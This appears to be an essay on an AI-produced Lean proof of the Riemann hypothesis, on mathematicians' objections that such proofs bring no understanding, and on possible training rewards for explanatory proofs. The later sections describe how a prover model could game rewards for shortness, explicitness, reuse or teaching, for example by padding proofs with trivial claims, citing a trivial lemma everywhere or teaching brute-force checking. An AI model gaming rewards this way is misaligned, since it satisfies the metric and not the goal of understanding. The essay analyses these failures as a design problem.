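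Certification took a day. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers to confirm that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors.

### What a proof offers besides certainty

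After the certification, Kevin Buzzard said: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A much smaller theorem shows what he was missing. For any whole number n, n³ − n is a multiple of 6. For example, 4³ − 4 is 60. Lean can prove this with one tactic:

```
example : ∀ n : ZMod 6, n ^ 3 - n = 0 := by decide
```

`ZMod 6` is arithmetic with remainders after division by 6, and `decide` makes Lean try all six remainders. The proof leaves no doubt, but it doesn't show why the result holds in all six cases.

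A better proof starts by writing n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). These are three consecutive numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, which explains why their product is always a multiple of 6. A similar argument shows that the product of four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 24, so the method also works on other problems.

Counting explains why n³ − n is always a multiple of 6 when n is a positive whole number. The number of ways to choose 3 people from a group of n + 1 is (n³ − n)/6, which must be a whole number. The same idea shows that the product of any k consecutive positive whole numbers is a multiple of 1 × 2 × … × k, a general result that checking remainders would not have suggested.

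The topologist William Thurston made the classic case for valuing understanding in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. The first proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because it relied on a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the result. He measured success by whether mathematics "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

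Tao applied this to AI in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He says a theorem enters the standard theory when someone states it in its natural generality, connects it to related results and gives it "its right proof rather than its first proof". For the small theorem above, trying six remainders could be the first proof and counting groups of people the right one. Tao calls this process the slowest and most valuable stage of mathematical work. He adds that AI depends on it, because earlier mathematicians produced the tidy theories in a model's training data this way.

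Tao also suggests that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it. A year before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg went further, saying in remarks quoted by Cutts that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof at all.

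This disagreement is mostly about what the word "proof" should mean. Someone can accept Ellenberg's definition and still be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The more important disagreement is whether producing such proofs helps or harms mathematics.

### The Fields medallists' objection

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark.

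The declaration argues that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can solve the problem without producing the insight or the simplified proof. It rushes to announce a solution, often before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited the earlier work they depend on. Supervisors also give students problems to develop their skills, and a machine's solution doesn't train anyone. The declaration warns that mass production of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

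Thurston's essay describes a human precedent from early in his career, when he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and within a few years most people had left it, although plenty of interesting questions remained. This is only one case, but it shows that correct proofs can drive people out of a field when they arrive faster than others can absorb them.

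OpenAI's bulk release came a month after the declaration. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results among its 722 papers, most of them from a single prompt. McBurnett downloaded and checked all the Lean proofs in the release, and says he did not understand any of them.

Even a readable paper may not explain the proof that Lean checked. Torres describes an article in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the Lean proof. A reader could therefore study the paper carefully and learn an argument that nobody has verified.

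The medallists' complaint is closely tied to the feedback loop. In *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides, Tao (2026) argues that AI companies prioritise mathematical problem-solving over many other uses because computers can check proofs and so much mathematics is available digitally. No program can check whether people understand a proof, so training has sped up problem-solving and left the other parts of mathematics to people. When solutions were scarce, counting them was a fair measure of progress, because solving a hard problem usually required a new technique that others could learn. Once a company optimises for solutions directly, the count can rise while the techniques remain hidden in the proof code.

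In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long rewarded output. Departments count papers, and journals compete for results. Doğan writes that it would be strange to build such institutions over decades and then blame machines for being good at what the institutions reward. This is a fair criticism of mathematicians, but it doesn't answer the warning about damage to the field. If anything, it makes the warning more plausible, because universities that count papers will give their staff a strong incentive to publish proofs they can't explain.

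The other reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and it challenges the objection more directly.

### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

Nguyen argues that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages by many authors, more than any individual can fully absorb, but mathematicians still cite the theorem. On this view, they can also use a machine-written proof that Lean has checked without fully understanding it.

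The Riemann hypothesis supports Nguyen unusually well, because mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then …". Since November, the conclusions of all these theorems have been known to be true. For example, Gary Miller's test for whether a number n is prime does a simple calculation with 2, 3, 4 and so on. Eric Bach later proved that if the generalised hypothesis is true, the test can stop at 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 calculations. A number that passes them all is now certainly prime, and nobody needs to know anything about theta lifts to be sure of it. The practical gain is small, since other tests already gave certain answers, but many other results also no longer depend on an unproved hypothesis.

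Someone who uses a theorem in this way learns only the stated result. Proving that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 by trying remainders, for example, doesn't help with the product of four consecutive numbers. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would bring ideas for other problems, which have to come from the proof itself. Nguyen accepts that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. The medallists worry about whether that community will still exist, and whether its members will want to spend their careers explaining results that a company has already announced.

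### Ten days of reading

After the Riemann announcement, at least, plenty of people volunteered. Much of their work was done with AI, and most of it appeared within ten days:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems on November 25. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000.
- Michael Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a guide to the original proof, which reached 265 pages by November 22, and later a 45-page outline of the shorter one.
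- Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude drafting, produced a readable account of 73 pages that lists the steps it takes on trust.
- Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument with links to the Lean code.
- The company Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of larger number systems, so far assuming three published theorems.

The shorter proof is the clearest success. It is less than a two-hundredth of the original's length, so nearly all of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary. At Cutts's reading speed, a person could read it in about 16 working days if the lines are the same length. Alpöge had predicted that the proof would be massively simplified, probably at once, and this happened within a week.

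The explanations had progressed less. Rubinstein's guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to 13 claims, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the last part of the argument and see what the rest must prove, but has to rely on Lean for the deepest part. The guide also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which should help anyone who continues the work.

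Axiom's extension suggests that the proof contains a method that works on other problems, which is one of the things mathematicians wanted. It could also weaken the medallists' argument, because if AI systems can adapt a method straight from the code, they may be able to prove new theorems before people understand the old ones. But the extension is to a closely related problem, and using the ideas in a distant field would be better evidence.

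The proof has not yet yielded a concept that explains the result the way counting groups of people explains the multiples of 6. Alpöge thinks finding one is the real task. According to McBurnett, Alpöge takes the argument's length as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right definitions, because "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment".

A rival proof shows that a readable argument has its own risks. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems. Around ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that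 the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove. Lean helped people understand this argument by locating exactly where it failed.

How well AI explains its own proofs varies a great deal. In August, Alpöge announced a solution to another well-known problem, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that its readers would struggle. A more systematic test, which Tao describes, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. Experts marked the answers for exposition as well as correctness, and for seven of the ten problems, at least one answer needed at most minor revisions.

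Tao's subtler complaint is that AI prose can be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the paper usually shows it, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and the reader knows where to slow down. AI writing tends to present hard and easy steps in the same confident tone. Better models may fix this, but a company would first need a way to tell a polished explanation from one that people learn from.

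### Rewarding short proofs

If training could reward understanding as easily as it rewards correctness, models might learn to produce proofs that people can understand, not just the first proof that passes the checker. The easiest candidate is to reward shorter proofs, since a program can count lines or tactics and Lean can confirm that the shorter proof still works.

*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a general model that rewrites Lean proofs. The user chooses what to improve, such as the number of tactics. The system shows the model the goals that remain after each tactic, which a Lean file normally leaves out, and then checks the new version. It made proofs from textbooks, competitions and research projects substantially shorter. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) then used length to train a model to shorten proofs, through expert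 iteration and reinforcement learning, with Lean rejecting any version that no longer worked. The model cut the length of Seed-Prover's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by about half, and shortened miniF2F proofs by much more. The shorter proofs also tended to check faster and made better training data for other provers.

Shortening proofs removes a lot of clutter that would get in a reader's way, but the shortest proof is often the least informative. A model rewarded for using few tactics would use `decide` for the theorem about n³ − n, because the proof with three consecutive numbers takes several steps. The shorter Riemann proof shows the same conflict on a large scale, since the edition for people to read is four times as long as the compact one.

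ImProver could also optimize proofs for a more explicit style, measured by the share of steps that state an intermediate claim. This is closer to what a reader wants, but a model can raise the score by adding obvious claims, such as that 1 is less than 2, without making the proof clearer.

### Rewarding reuse

Another candidate is how often later proofs use a lemma. A lemma that appears in many proofs may capture a real idea, and AI provers seem to reuse earlier results less than they could. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results cited in AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with those cited in Euclid's own proofs. Citations in separate AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled Euclid's. The AI systems tended to build arguments from basic tools where Euclid cited a later, more established result. This difference was more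 likely for propositions with more complex proofs. It fits Aryal's finding that OpenAI's proofs made less than a third of the savings available from reusing facts.

A reward for reuse would discourage this habit, but a prover could earn the reward by proving that x + 0 = x and citing that in every proof. Stricter rules could exclude such cases, for example by counting a citation only if removing the lemma would make the later proof much longer. However, later use was the weakest sign of an important theorem in Gangloff's tests.

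The rule also can't be applied until there are later proofs to count. The chain of theta lifts might be the start of a new theory or a trick that works only for zeta functions and their relatives. Nobody could tell which from the citations in its first ten days, and waiting for the answer might delay a training run for years.

### Rewarding successful teaching

Thurston's measure of success suggests a more direct test, which is to explain the proof to a student and see what the student can do afterwards. The student could be another model, which would make the test fast. A training program could give the student a set of related problems before and after it reads the explanation, and use the improvement as the reward. If the student's score rose from 20% to 50%, the model that explained the proof would receive a reward of 0.3.

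Suppose the lesson is about n³ − n, and the student is tested on proofs of similar facts, such as that n⁵ − n is always a multiple of 30. A teacher could tell the student to try every remainder. The student would check 30 cases, get full marks and have no idea why any of these facts is true. A question about the product of k consecutive numbers for every k would expose this, because the student couldn't answer it by checking a finite list of remainders. But only someone who already understands the better proof would think of asking that question, and nobody can yet write such a test for the Riemann proof.

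A student model might also learn from material that is useless to people, such as 76,000 lines of Lean or a long list of tricks, and perhaps solve new problems without needing an explanation. This would be valuable to a company that wants more theorems, but it would not give Buzzard the reason he is looking for.

Testing people avoids that problem but has others. Readers often feel they have understood a fluent explanation, so a reward based on their ratings would favour the smooth prose that Tao warns about. A fairer test would be whether they can solve new problems or answer an expert's questions after a talk, as Tao's rule for publication requires. That is hard to fake, but it takes weeks of study for each proof and needs an examiner who knows the subject. A model could attempt millions of proofs in Lean in the time it took to get a few such results on its explanations.
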